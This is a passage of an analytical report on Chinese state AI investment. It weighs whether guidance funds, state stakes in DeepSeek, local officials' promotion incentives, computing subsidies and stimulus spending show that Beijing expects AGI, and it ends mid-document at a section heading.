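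Government funds put 23% of their money into AI firms, only slightly more than the 21% that private funds did. If the state had held unusually high expectations of AI and acted on them through these funds, the difference should have been larger. But the data end in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show whether officials in Beijing changed their minds afterwards.

Government funds were also more spread out than private funds, which clustered in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds were distributed roughly in line with where AI firms were, and leaned slightly towards poorer provinces. Beraja and colleagues suggest that they filled in for private investors missing from those provinces. This is useful regional policy, but an investor looking for frontier labs would have little reason to spread its money this way.

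Private funds also picked firms that had, on average, already produced three times as much software at the time of investment as those picked by government funds. The government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023, although the privately backed firms still produced more in total. Fast growth is easier from a low base, since a firm with one product needs only five more to grow by 500%. Beraja and colleagues partly deal with this by also adjusting for firms' age and earlier output, but the government funds may still have picked firms that would have grown anyway. A count of software products also doesn't measure how advanced the software was. The results give some support to guidance funds as industrial policy, but have little bearing on AGI.

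In 4,115 cases, government and private funds invested in the same AI company, and the government fund invested first in about 71% of them. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when government money had reached it through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors were responding more to the government's choice of company than to its money. If so, some private investment in Chinese AI follows government policy and isn't separate evidence of what investors expect from the technology.

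### Labs, chips and robots

There seems to be no published breakdown of guidance-fund money between frontier labs, chips, robots and applications. The nearest substitute is *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a report for the data firm PitchBook that covers all venture investment in Chinese AI, private and state. Software companies received 40% of the $10.5 billion invested in 2025, computer hardware companies 26% and chip companies 15%. Investors linked to the government took part in more than 140 deals that year, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018, and were especially active in chips.

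The software figure combines labs with companies that sell ordinary business software, so it doesn't show how much the labs received. The labs are easier to identify among the largest deals. PitchBook's list of the ten largest since 2023 includes two rounds for Moonshot and one each for Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun, all of which develop large models. The two largest deals were for Rokid, which makes smart glasses, and Avatr, which makes electric cars. The list also includes a $700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025, which seems to conflict with reports that DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026.

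State investors now matter so much that these totals partly reflect their choices. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that they supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Chen also reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged investors to start early, keep their investments small, think long term and favour "hard technology". Long-term investment would suit a frontier lab, but small, early investments wouldn't help one that already needs tens of billions of yuan.

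New local funds mostly follow the "hard technology" part of that advice. The fund-news round-up *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (姚, 2026) lists several from one week in June 2026. Beijing's state companies set up a 22-billion-yuan fund with a 15-year life to invest in advanced industries and the reform of state firms. Wuhan's first city-level AI fund has 1 billion yuan and concentrates on humanoid robots, sensors and chips. Changsha announced 5 billion yuan for smart equipment, low-altitude aircraft and biomanufacturing. None of the descriptions mentions training large models.

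Robots have attracted particularly large investments since the industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023. For the first nine months of 2025, Wang counts 610 funding rounds for Chinese companies that put AI into robots and other machines, worth about 50 billion yuan from state and private investors. The average round was about 82 million yuan. DeepSeek later raised about 50 billion yuan in a single round.

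The national AI fund's portfolio should be the most revealing, because central ministries set the fund up specifically for AI. Verdict, a business news site, noted that the fund appeared shortly after the United States tightened its chip controls. An industry ministry official quoted in McKay's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* said it is for early-stage projects. Wang says it covers everything from computing power and data to applications, especially robots and self-driving vehicles.

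The fund's purchases are mostly unknown. In October 2026 another ministry official said that it had invested in a number of good projects, but 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) pointed out that the official didn't name them or give any sums. A few are known from other sources. 每日经济新闻's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026) reported in July that company records show a stake in a small chip designer in Beijing. An online investor directory, Fundable's *国家人工智能产业投资基金*, lists the robot maker Deep Robotics. The fund has also invested in DeepSeek. So few purchases are known that outsiders can't calculate what share goes to labs.

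From what is known, the guidance funds made many small investments across many places and industries up to the end of 2025. A fund built on AGI expectations would probably instead hold large stakes in a few frontier labs, help them pay for training, and tolerate years of losses. It would have no reason to require local reinvestment or to ask for its money back when a lab missed a revenue target.

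This is only limited evidence that the funds didn't expect AGI. A fund that expected AGI would also invest in chips, because training needs them, and might invest in robots for the AI to operate. There were also few frontier labs to invest in. DeepSeek, one of the best, wasn't looking for investors in 2024, so even a fund manager who was sure it would build AGI would have had trouble buying a share.

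### State money in DeepSeek

State investors have since joined some of the largest financing rounds for model companies, which is the best evidence against the claim that the state only wants chips and factory robots. The most important case is DeepSeek, which raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. The October round alone was larger than PitchBook's total for all Chinese AI venture deals in 2025, so any breakdown that ends in 2025 is badly out of date.

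DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told its investors that he was pursuing AGI, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). At a private meeting in July, he told investors that AGI came before maximising profit, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026).

State investors supplied just 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. That is about 1 billion yuan, the amount that the national AI fund invested. Earlier reports had suggested that the Big Fund would lead the round, but Jiang found that Liang himself was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money. The national AI fund was exempt from the terms for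 other outside investors, who had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The exemption suggests that the government cared more about having a direct stake in DeepSeek than about paying for its research.

In the second round the state's share jumped to 27%, or about 28 billion yuan. The national AI fund again put in 1 billion. The rest of the state money came from state-owned companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom, the brokers CICC and Citic Securities, and the insurer China Life, which each invested 2 to 8 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirms the 8 billion figure from company records, in which China Mobile and a Citic entity each account for about 7.7% of the round.

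China Mobile's 8 billion yuan stands out among these sums because it equals about a fifth of what the company plans to spend on computing networks this year. If China's leadership told the company to invest, the stake would be some evidence that the leadership expects AGI, though it could also have wanted to keep DeepSeek, a national champion, well funded and in Chinese hands. China Mobile's managers might instead have decided on their own, since the company sells computing power and DeepSeek needs a lot of it. None of the reports establishes who made the decision.

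The financial companies had an even simpler reason to invest, since a broker or an insurer could expect a quick profit without having any view on AGI. The first round valued DeepSeek at about 350 billion yuan before the new money, and the target for the second, four months later, was around 500 billion. DeepSeek may go public in Shanghai early in 2027 and has hired Citic Securities to prepare the listing.

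DeepSeek also influenced the state's share by choosing its investors. China Money Network reports that DeepSeek preferred government and corporate funds and turned away private funds that had raised money from individuals. It also doubled the round partway through, partly because the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of fundraising, and partly because it wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended. Part of the state's larger contribution therefore reflects DeepSeek's need for more money and its choice of investors.

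State investors put about 29 billion yuan into DeepSeek across both rounds. That is a large sum for one start-up, but less than a tenth of the 344 billion yuan that the Big Fund raised for chips in its third round. The national AI fund contributed only 2 billion of the 29 billion, and it invested the same amount in October as in June even though the October round was twice as large. If its managers had become convinced that DeepSeek was close to AGI, they would probably have tried to buy more.

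## Local officials, promotion and competition between cities

Local governments also pay for AI outside the guidance funds. They subsidise companies' computing bills and have state-owned firms build data centres. A successful project can help the officials who approved it win a better post. According to the "promotion tournament" theory, local officials compete for these posts by outdoing one another on targets their superiors can measure. If the theory is right, a city could spend heavily on AI even if its officials had never considered AGI.

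### How officials compete

China's central government sits above provinces, prefectures, counties and townships. Each of these has a head of government, such as a governor or mayor, and a party secretary, who is usually more powerful. Luo and colleagues describe how the Communist Party's Organization Department oversees appointments, evaluations and promotions at every level. In practice, the party committee at each level chooses most of the leaders one level down. Mayors therefore have to impress provincial leaders, and governors have to impress central leaders.

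Economic growth has long been local officials' main target, since their superiors can easily compare it between places. For computing projects, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), from the Chinese business blog 赛格大道, superiors judge localities by the money invested, the number of server racks and the total computing capacity. Data centre operators care about other figures, such as rack occupancy and hours of chip time sold, so a centre can do very well on the officials' measures and still lose money.

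The timing also suits officials, who usually change posts every three to five years. According to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary on idle centres, a computing centre takes two to three years to build. A cluster of 10,000 chips then needs six to eight years to earn back its cost, with a high risk of losses in the first two or three. An official who approves a centre soon after arriving can open it before leaving, and a successor has to deal with most of the losses. Spending the same money on basic research might give the official nothing to report.

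National programmes add to the competition. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese AI policy, explains that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get a share of national funds, and that officials who have done so then want results to show. Provinces also compete to be included in central plans. Since 2022 the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme has steered data centres towards places with cheap electricity, through eight national hubs. Shaanxi wasn't chosen as a hub, but it built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks in the hope of becoming one later, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary from an Australian think tank.

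### Growth or connections

Researchers disagree about whether the party promotes the officials with the best results. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that it does. The paper uses records of which top provincial leaders moved up or left office between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. This is a correlation, and the party may have sent its favourites to provinces that were going to grow anyway.

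*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) challenged the theory with data on the Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials from whom the party draws its Politburo. The paper found "no evidence" that strong growth had earned anyone a higher party rank at any congress since the economic reforms began, as quoted in *How to get ahead in China's Communist Party* on the political science site Good Authority. Factional ties to top leaders, education and the amount of revenue a province collected all mattered much more.

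Li and Zhou studied who was promoted from or left a provincial post, while Shih and colleagues studied rank within the party elite, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016), a study of patronage, says in its literature review that research on provincial leaders finds only some correlation between growth and promotion. The evidence that growth affects careers is firmer at lower levels of government, although the effect isn't always a promotion. Overall, factional ties may matter more than growth.

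Lower levels of government are especially important for AI spending because cities and counties sponsor many of the new data centres. Even small towns have joined in. In July 2026, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported a plan for a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong. That is more than China's three telecom operators together are likely to spend on computing in 2026, but the park isn't due to be finished until 2030 and the full sum may never be spent.

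Even if Shih and colleagues are right, local officials still have reasons to build. If collecting revenue helps a career, a data centre that promises taxes is attractive. The business newspaper Yicai (2026), in the editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾*, blames the overbuilding on this kind of incentive, since local governments expect computing centres to bring in tax revenue and raise their GDP figures. An official who depends on a patron might also build a data centre to support the patron's policies.

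### Following Beijing after 2013

The promotion tournament seems to have changed since Li and Zhou's data ended. Luo and colleagues found in a University of Chicago working paper that promotion after 2013 went to officials who carried out central policy. At the same time, Beijing was tightening its control over local policy, ministry by ministry.

The paper also helps explain why so many cities can have the same AI programme. Officials competing for the same promotion are often reluctant to copy one another, because adopting a rival's policy makes the rival look good. The party tends to post officials with similar prospects to economically similar places, so the policies they avoid are often the ones that would suit their areas best. This reluctance mostly disappears once Beijing adopts a policy, because a mayor who sets up an AI programme after a neighbouring city does can then present it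 as loyalty to Beijing.

A University of Pennsylvania study of industrial policy by Fang and colleagues found that cities follow the industries chosen by higher levels of government more closely when their leaders face fiercer competition for promotion. So do poorer places and cities with few connections to the level above. The last result would make sense if connections can partly replace visible obedience, as the work on factions suggests.

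A city's choice of industries may reflect its leader's last job. Fang and colleagues found that the industries a city supports often change when a new leader arrives, and tend to resemble those supported by the leader's previous city. If a mayor moves from a city with an AI programme to one without, the second city may soon start one, even if its residents' and officials' views on AGI have not changed.

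A city may therefore spend on AI simply because Beijing named it as a priority. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, offers some evidence that this happened after the national AI plan of 2017. By May 2023 local governments had issued more than 6,000 policies that mentioned AI, including over 500 with AI in the title. Khanal and colleagues searched central and provincial documents for terms related to defence, national security and international competition. The provinces concentrated on their own economies and didn't share the central government's security ambitions for AI. This isn't surprising, since provinces have little responsibility for defence, but it shows that local governments can adopt a central AI policy without sharing the reasons for it.

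The latest local five-year plans, for 2026 to 2030, give little sign that cities consider AI exceptional. 赛格大道 cites a count by a Yicai research institute in which 119 cities named AI among the industries they wanted to develop, while 257 named low-altitude and general aviation and 212 named new materials. China has 293 prefecture-level cities, so most didn't name AI. Some probably planned to use AI in other industries without listing it separately, but a city government that expected AGI by 2030 would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

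Both studies also suggest that much of this spending will disappoint. Luo and colleagues found that Beijing's industrial policies suited local conditions less well than local governments' own policies, judging by existing supply chains and by where private firms had wanted to invest, and did less to increase output, patents and exports. Fang and colleagues found that copying the industries of pioneering cities often had no benefit or did harm.

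### The competition over computing vouchers

The clearest example of cities competing over AI is the computing voucher, a local subsidy that typically covers 30 to 60% of a company's bill for renting computing power. The national planning agency encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and American Affairs lists Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Shandong and Henan among the places that now issue them.

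*警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), an investigation by Outlook Weekly, a magazine from the state news agency Xinhua, found that cities use vouchers to lure companies from one another. The richest places offer the most, and in some of them companies can combine subsidies from several levels of government.

| Place | What the voucher pays | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 80% of training fees | American Affairs |
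| Hangzhou | up to 60% of computing costs, and up to $1.1 million per voucher | American Affairs |
| Beijing | 40% for Chinese-made computing power, 30% for foreign | American Affairs |
| A southern city | up to 10 million yuan a year per company | Outlook Weekly |
| A north-eastern provincial capital | up to 1 million yuan a year per company | Outlook Weekly |

These figures are hard to compare exactly. Outlook Weekly puts the top subsidy rate in the leading Yangtze delta cities at 50% before companies combine schemes, so Shanghai's 80% may apply only to certain costs or include several schemes.

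The sums are small for a frontier lab. The southern city's limit of 10 million yuan is about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in October. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and a major data-centre city, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for all its computing vouchers, according to 廉 (2026) in the national statistics bureau's newspaper. Vouchers of this size can help a start-up adapt an existing model for hospitals or factories but would make almost no difference to a company training a frontier model.

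Hangzhou's other rewards also favour applications. The city pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model openly available, and 5 million yuan for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek, so its officials almost certainly know about frontier models. They may think DeepSeek doesn't need a few million yuan from the city, but the scheme still looks like ordinary industrial policy.

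Outlook Weekly's reporters interviewed officials in several Yangtze delta cities. The officials knew they should adapt AI plans to local conditions and means, but they feared missing an opportunity or falling behind neighbouring cities, which kept raising their subsidies. One city in the delta was strong in manufacturing and needed little computing power. It introduced vouchers anyway, to match its neighbours, and couldn't find takers for some of them. Elsewhere, a local government built a large computing centre although local demand would fill less than a third of it.

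Some companies responded to the subsidies, though not always as the cities had hoped. A Jiangsu software company set up a joint venture in Shanghai, where the city offered subsidies and found it a partner. Others opened branches wherever subsidies were generous, and officials had trouble telling whether those branches would bring real business. A Suzhou company that makes chip-design software moved its headquarters to Shanghai, but its vice-president credited the city's industry and its help with trial projects more than its computing policy.

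The magazine doesn't name most of the cities or estimate how common such cases are. Because it is a central publication, its editors may also find it convenient to blame local officials for waste. But the officials' explanations are fairly believable, since admitting that they copied their neighbours doesn't reflect well on them. Officials could feel this pressure without believing in AGI, as long as they believed that the next city's subsidy would look better than theirs.

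### Building around the limits

Beijing has tried to prevent idle data centres by restricting which ones local governments and state-owned firms may build. Outlook Weekly found two common ways round the restrictions. Some local governments ask a private company to lead the project, using both its own and rented equipment, and to help attract other companies to the city. Others have a state-owned firm buy servers and offer computing power to small businesses without formally building a computing centre.

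The head of a state-owned firm in eastern China openly described the advantages of the second method without mentioning AGI. The method avoids the regulators' informal instructions, puts less strain on the firm's cash, leaves the firm with chips it can keep and helps the local government bring in investment.

The firms often pay for the officials' ambitions. The head of another local state-owned firm said the government wanted cheap computing power to attract companies, but private operators refused to provide it at that price, so the state firm had to. The subsidies go to the companies that rent the chips, so the firm can cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment.

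These workarounds seem to contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that the party now rewards obedience. Ambitious officials probably evade central rules because Beijing has given them two conflicting instructions, to develop AI and not to overbuild. A new computing centre or a newly arrived AI company is easy to count as progress in developing AI, but overbuilding may become visible only years later, when the centre fails to find customers and the official has moved on.

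Many centres fail to find customers. By mid-2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use. 赛格大道 cites a government research academy's estimate that customers used only 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours on offer in 2025, or 36.8%. 郭 reports that the three telecom operators make money from their centres overall and that the big cloud companies are close to doing so. Local state-owned platforms, however, are among the operators with the most idle capacity.

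Another common estimate is that average chip utilisation is below 30%. *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), by the blog 科技四少, traces it to Zhang Jin, a Tencent Cloud manager. Zhang estimated that chips run on average at 60% of their rated speed and 50% of their full load, and multiplied the two to get 30%. Part of the missing 70% is therefore inefficiency in working chips rather than idle chips.

A believer in AGI could also build a data centre that ends up empty, so idleness alone doesn't show why a city built it. The choice of chips is more informative. Local platforms often bought low- or mid-range chips that can't meet the demands of large models, while the internet companies bought advanced chips and ran them at full capacity. An official who wanted to help build AGI would have had little use for the weaker chips. But the best chips were scarce, so some cities may have bought weaker ones because they couldn't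 get better ones.

### Why Beijing is holding cities back

According to The Strategist, Xi Jinping complained at a high-level party meeting in 2025 that local projects always seemed to involve AI, computing power or electric cars, and asked whether every province needed such industries. He also warned against officials who invest recklessly and leave before the debts come due, which is much the behaviour one would expect from officials competing in the promotion tournament.

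According to The Strategist, Beijing has told data centres to keep utilisation at 60% or higher, and has ruled out new large centres in cities where the existing ones run below 50%. In May 2026, *走出算力产业发展误区*, published in the central government's newspaper Economic Daily, criticised localities that put building computing centres ahead of using them.

The most recent warning came on 25 November 2026 from Study Times, the newspaper of the party's central school for officials. Its article *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (roughly, "The supply of computing power must avoid a headlong rush") accused many localities of grabbing land and resources early as an "entry ticket" to the industry, and of buying chips without finding out what customers needed. The article warned that if the centres fail commercially, local state-owned firms could face years of debt, and the losses might even threaten the financial system.

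Beijing may want the money concentrated rather than reduced, and there is good evidence for that, so its warnings to provinces to build less don't necessarily mean that China's leaders don't expect AGI. The same Study Times article predicts that the computing industry will keep growing. Visiting the data-centre city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia in October 2026, Xi said that the industry was developing ever faster and had broad prospects, according to Xinhua. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that the planning agency has cited projections of about 4 trillion yuan in new computing investment from 2026 to 2030, or 800 billion a year.

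Ulanqab is one place where data centres are being concentrated. Its data centres, including planned ones, now total about 12.5 gigawatts, according to 赛格大道, compared with 1.2 gigawatts in operation in 2025. The planned centres may not all open, but Beijing clearly isn't trying to stop construction there.

So the central government does want to concentrate computing capacity, but that doesn't show whether it expects AGI, because a planner with no interest in AGI would also put data centres where electricity is cheap and try to keep them full. The purpose of the capacity is better evidence, since a leadership that expected AGI would want much of it in the hands of a few labs for very large training runs. In Ulanqab the capacity is spread over 109 signed projects. Xi talked there about coordinating computing with electricity and water supplies, extending local industrial chains and turning computing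 power into economic development. Economic Daily similarly calls for computing power to serve industry, transport, energy and tourism. These are the aims of industrial and regional policy, though a government might not announce a plan to build AGI even if it had one.

Xi's question from 2025 is also slight evidence against a belief in AGI. He mentioned AI alongside electric cars, as one more industry every province wanted. Someone who thought AI was uniquely decisive might have set it apart. But Xi was talking to local officials about duplication, and a leader certain of AGI could still object to every province building its own computing centre.

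The utilisation rules are similarly weak evidence, because Beijing would be about as likely to introduce them whether or not it expected AGI within a few years. Beijing judges data centres by whether they have customers now, while a government that expected AGI soon might tolerate half-empty centres as a reserve for when labs needed them. But a reserve of chips that can't train large models would be of little use, so a leadership preparing for AGI might well have introduced the same rules.

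The restraint is much better evidence about the local spending itself. If Beijing is trying to stop a city from building a centre, the money spent on it can't show what Beijing expects from AI. Foreign estimates that combine local and national projects include some of this money, so they partly count spending that Xi has discouraged as evidence of his beliefs.

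## AI construction as a replacement for property investment

The decline of property development gives local governments another reason to build computing centres. For years a Chinese city could sell land to developers, spend the proceeds on roads and utilities, and count the new flats towards its growth target. Until 2021, local governments routinely drew more than 40% of their revenue from land sales, according to the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research organisation. Those sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.15 trillion in 2025, as Wright reports in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026).

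Growth targets fell much less than property investment. Beijing aimed for growth of about 5% in recent years and 4.5 to 5% in 2026. Governments therefore needed something else to build, and data centres are large, quick to put up and politically welcome.

### How stimulus money reaches computing

Chinese governments could pay for data centres as stimulus before ChatGPT existed. In July 2020, during the pandemic, the finance ministry told local governments to use special bonds for "new infrastructure", an official term that covers data centres and 5G networks, as well as for urbanisation and big transport and water projects. In May 2022 the State Council made new infrastructure a priority for these bonds, as part of a package to stabilise the economy. In December 2024 it let local governments use more of the bond money as project capital, the share of the cost that a sponsor must put up before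 banks will lend the rest. The 22 eligible sectors included computing equipment. All three steps appear in *专项债的前世今生与未来（2015—2025年）*, a history of the bonds by two brokerage analysts (Luo and Niu, 2025).

Local governments were permitted to spend on computing, but little identifiable spending followed, and far more of their special bond money went to supporting property. Cao (2026), in *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望*, counts 1.67 trillion yuan of new special bonds between January and 20 June 2026. New infrastructure received 7.9 billion yuan of that, or less than 0.5%. Local governments issued 19 times as much, 152 billion yuan, to build up land reserves, which includes buying back idle plots to support the property market.

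The 7.9 billion yuan figure may be too low, because a computing centre inside an industrial park could be counted under urban and industrial-park infrastructure, Cao's largest category at 514 billion yuan.

Individual project lists help a little. The Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's *上海市2025年市级新增地方政府债券资金安排表（第二次）* (2025) lists 17 projects worth 9.6 billion yuan. Thirteen are railway or metro lines, which take 87% of the money, and none is identified as a data centre. A 2024 list from the same bureau appears to include 420 million yuan for an AI laboratory's permanent premises, but that money came from an ordinary government bond and paid for a building rather than chips.

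Central government bonds are even less informative. According to Zhu Caiyun (2025), the 2025 budget included 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long treasury bonds, of which 300 billion would help households trade in old goods for new ones. There seems to be no official figure for how much of the rest went to computing.

The best evidence that stimulus money reaches AI comes from the policy banks, three state banks that lend for government purposes. In April 2025 the Politburo proposed a new financing tool to expand investment (Zhu Yanran, *China to Roll Out USD71 Billion Funding Tool to Buttress Investment*, 2025). The banks paid out the tool's 500 billion yuan that autumn, all as project capital. The planning agency said the money had gone mainly to the digital economy, AI, and consumer and urban infrastructure (Porylo, *China CNY500 Billion Policy Instruments Disbursed*). Analysts quoted in China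 Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025) saw a strategic shift away from traditional infrastructure.

Huanqiu's *5000亿元“准财政”资金到位,预计撬动超7万亿投资* gives the banks' own figures. The China Development Bank put 98 billion yuan into 317 projects in the digital economy, AI and consumption. The Export-Import Bank put more than 40% of its 100 billion yuan into digital and AI projects. These total at least 138 billion yuan, but neither bank says how much of it paid for computing. The banks also seem to apply these labels loosely, since the Agricultural Development Bank counted its entire 150 billion yuan as support for the same key areas.

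A larger round of 800 billion yuan, intended to steady investment and support growth, began in September 2026. Du (2026) reports in *China Starts Deploying USD119.3 Billion Through New Financing Tool* that one of the first projects was a pumped-storage power station.

### The size of the gap

AI investment is far too small to make up for the decline in property. Tian, Wright and Feng (2026) compared the two for Rhodium in *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, using official tables for 2023 and their own estimates for 2025.

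| Billion yuan | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property services and housing construction | 21,091 | 15,455 | −5,636 |
| Electric vehicles, without batteries | 2,722 | 3,953 | +1,231 |
| AI, including software | 790 | 1,264 | +474 |
| AI infrastructure alone | 201 | 408 | +207 |

The fall in property was 27 times the rise in AI infrastructure, and electric vehicles offset about six times as much of it as AI infrastructure did. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the property row measures final demand, while the AI rows include imported chips, which add nothing to China's output. A stricter comparison would probably make AI look even smaller.

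Rhodium forecasts 932 billion yuan of AI spending in 2026, about 470 billion more than in 2025. Property shrank by an average of 2,800 billion a year between 2023 and 2025, so even a record year for AI would make up for only about a sixth of a typical year's loss.

AI is also a small part of all Chinese investment. A Chinese summary of Rhodium's financing report, by the research group TOP创新区研究院, puts AI's share at only about 1.5 to 2% even in 2027, but doesn't make clear whether the estimate is Rhodium's own. That share roughly fits Rhodium's forecast of 1.2 trillion yuan for that year. Together they would imply total investment of 60 to 80 trillion yuan. In Ji's *As China's economy lumbers amid property crisis*, Lu Ting, chief China economist at the bank Nomura, estimates that AI investment slightly exceeds 1 trillion yuan a year, much less than property investment in the 2010s.

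Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary. Caixin's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026) puts AI's contribution at about 0.3% of GDP, far less than the drag from property. Yicai's more hopeful commentary, *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth*, notes that exports of AI-related products rose 37% in the first four months of 2026 and supplied 44% of total export growth. But China can earn this export income from other countries' AI booms without building data centres at home.

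None of this rules out stimulus as a motive, because governments often try remedies that are too small. But it suggests that a leadership interested mainly in growth would have put more effort into other measures.

### Few jobs, no land sales and ageing chips

Caixin's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (September 2026) describes local governments using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres in place of property. It calls their hope that this investment will bring growth and revenue "a mirage", because AI differs from property in the jobs it creates, its effect on consumption and whether it can pay for itself.

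AI construction creates far fewer jobs than property. Tian and colleagues report that construction and property employed 87 million people in 2023, or 12% of the workforce. They also found that the median listed chipmaker had 830 employees and the median listed cement maker, a typical supplier to the building trade, had 20,174. The chipmakers did pay three times as much. Building a data centre employs construction workers too, but much of the budget goes on servers made elsewhere.

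Some of the remaining benefits go to the places that need them least. In Yicai's *AI Drives Economic Growth But Its Impact Is Limited*, Lu warns that AI favours Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, which have at most 7% of China's population, and will take jobs from smaller cities. Lu still recommends more investment in data centres and power infrastructure. An economist can therefore support computing projects for growth while doubting that AI will rescue the economy.

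A housing project also brought a city money at the start, when the developer bought the land, whereas a computing centre often costs the city money, and the city may then pay companies to use it, through vouchers. The equipment also ages quickly. TOP创新区研究院 compares AI chips to second-hand phones, since nobody can say what a batch will be worth in two or three years. Lenders have already lost money on these chips. One company in Sichuan had raised cash by selling its chips to leasing companies and renting them back, and when it went bankrupt, 15 leasing companies suffered losses.

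Officials who understood all this and wanted only growth would do better to fund metro lines or trade-in subsidies, and most identifiable stimulus money does go to such measures. But officials whose superiors judge them by the amount invested may still build a computing centre.

### Did spending follow growth or chips?

If AI spending were mainly a substitute for property investment, it should have risen sharply when the property slump began in 2021. Beijing reported economic growth of only 3% in 2022, against a target of about 5.5%. Yet AI infrastructure investment was only 201 billion yuan in 2023, less than a quarter of what Rhodium expects for this year.

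The policy-bank tool fits the stimulus explanation better. Official GDP growth slowed from 5.4% in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.2% in the second and 4.8% in the third, according to Xinhua (2025), and the banks paid out the money just after the third quarter. The Politburo had proposed the tool in April, before the figures showed a slowdown, but a trade conflict with the United States had already made a slowdown likely.

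That tool was an exception to a fairly tight budget. According to Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025), government spending provided no additional stimulus in the second half of 2025 and may have held the economy back, while investment fell substantially.

The explanations are easier to tell apart in 2026. Rhodium estimates that growth in AI capital spending rose from 33% in 2025 to 103% in 2026. If a stronger push for stimulus had caused the acceleration, other stimulus should have increased too. But Beijing lowered its growth target for 2026 and kept the special-bond quota at 4.4 trillion yuan, and by late June local governments had issued 1% fewer new special bonds than a year earlier. The policy-bank tool did grow, but the banks did not start paying out the new round until September, after the companies had raised their budgets.

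The supply of AI chips improved in 2026, and people were using AI much more. TOP创新区研究院 cites official figures showing that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used in China each day rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. A company with that much new demand, and finally able to get chips, would build data centres even if the economy were booming.

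A weak economy gives the internet companies a reason to spend less on AI. Rhodium Group points out that they pay for it partly with profits from online shopping and advertising, which fall when households cut back.

The property slump may help technology companies borrow, though. New lending by Chinese banks has fallen from a peak of 24 trillion yuan a year in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion, according to Wright, and banks struggle to find customers who will pay more than 3% interest. A bank that once lent to property developers may be glad to lend to Tencent instead. The slump would then make AI investment cheaper without any official having chosen AI as stimulus. Easier borrowing from mainland banks can't explain much of ByteDance's increase, the largest this year, because the company reportedly relied mainly on loans from outside mainland China.

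Beijing was also restricting data centres during the slump. A 2024 government plan limits new centres in cities where existing ones are half-empty. The limit is likely to restrict construction most in places with few customers and weak economies, where the case for stimulus would be strongest.

### Promises made to win approval

Official documents often justify AI projects by the growth they will bring, but this doesn't prove that growth was the motive. A project's sponsor has to convince whoever approves the money. If the money is meant to support the economy, the sponsor will promise to support it, whether the real aim is a promotion, a supply of Chinese chips or a bet on AGI.

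Special bonds encourage such promises because they are meant for projects that can repay their debt from their own income. One example is a March 2024 bond plan for a digital infrastructure project from Longyang, a district in the south-western province of Yunnan. The plan has sections on economic and social benefits, followed by about ten pages on the income the project will earn.

Such forecasts are often unreliable. Luo and Niu describe local governments that inflated the expected income of projects, sometimes with figures that consultants had made up. Some applied for projects they had already finished. In 2023 the projects behind special bonds earned 225 billion yuan, less than 1% of the outstanding debt. If applicants invent income figures because the form requires them, they may be no more careful about the growth they promise.

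National officials make similar promises on a larger scale. In January 2025 they projected that new data infrastructure would lead to about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium China (2026) pointed out that Bloomberg reported this sum in June 2026 as a new plan for data centres. The original figure was a forecast of total investment, including by companies, not money the government had set aside.

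How governments respond to rule changes is better evidence of their motives than what they write. If a city had been planning roads and switched to a computing centre once bonds could pay for it, the city probably wanted a project more than computing. If a city kept building computing centres after Beijing stopped offering money, it must have had a reason besides that money.

### Nationally and in particular places

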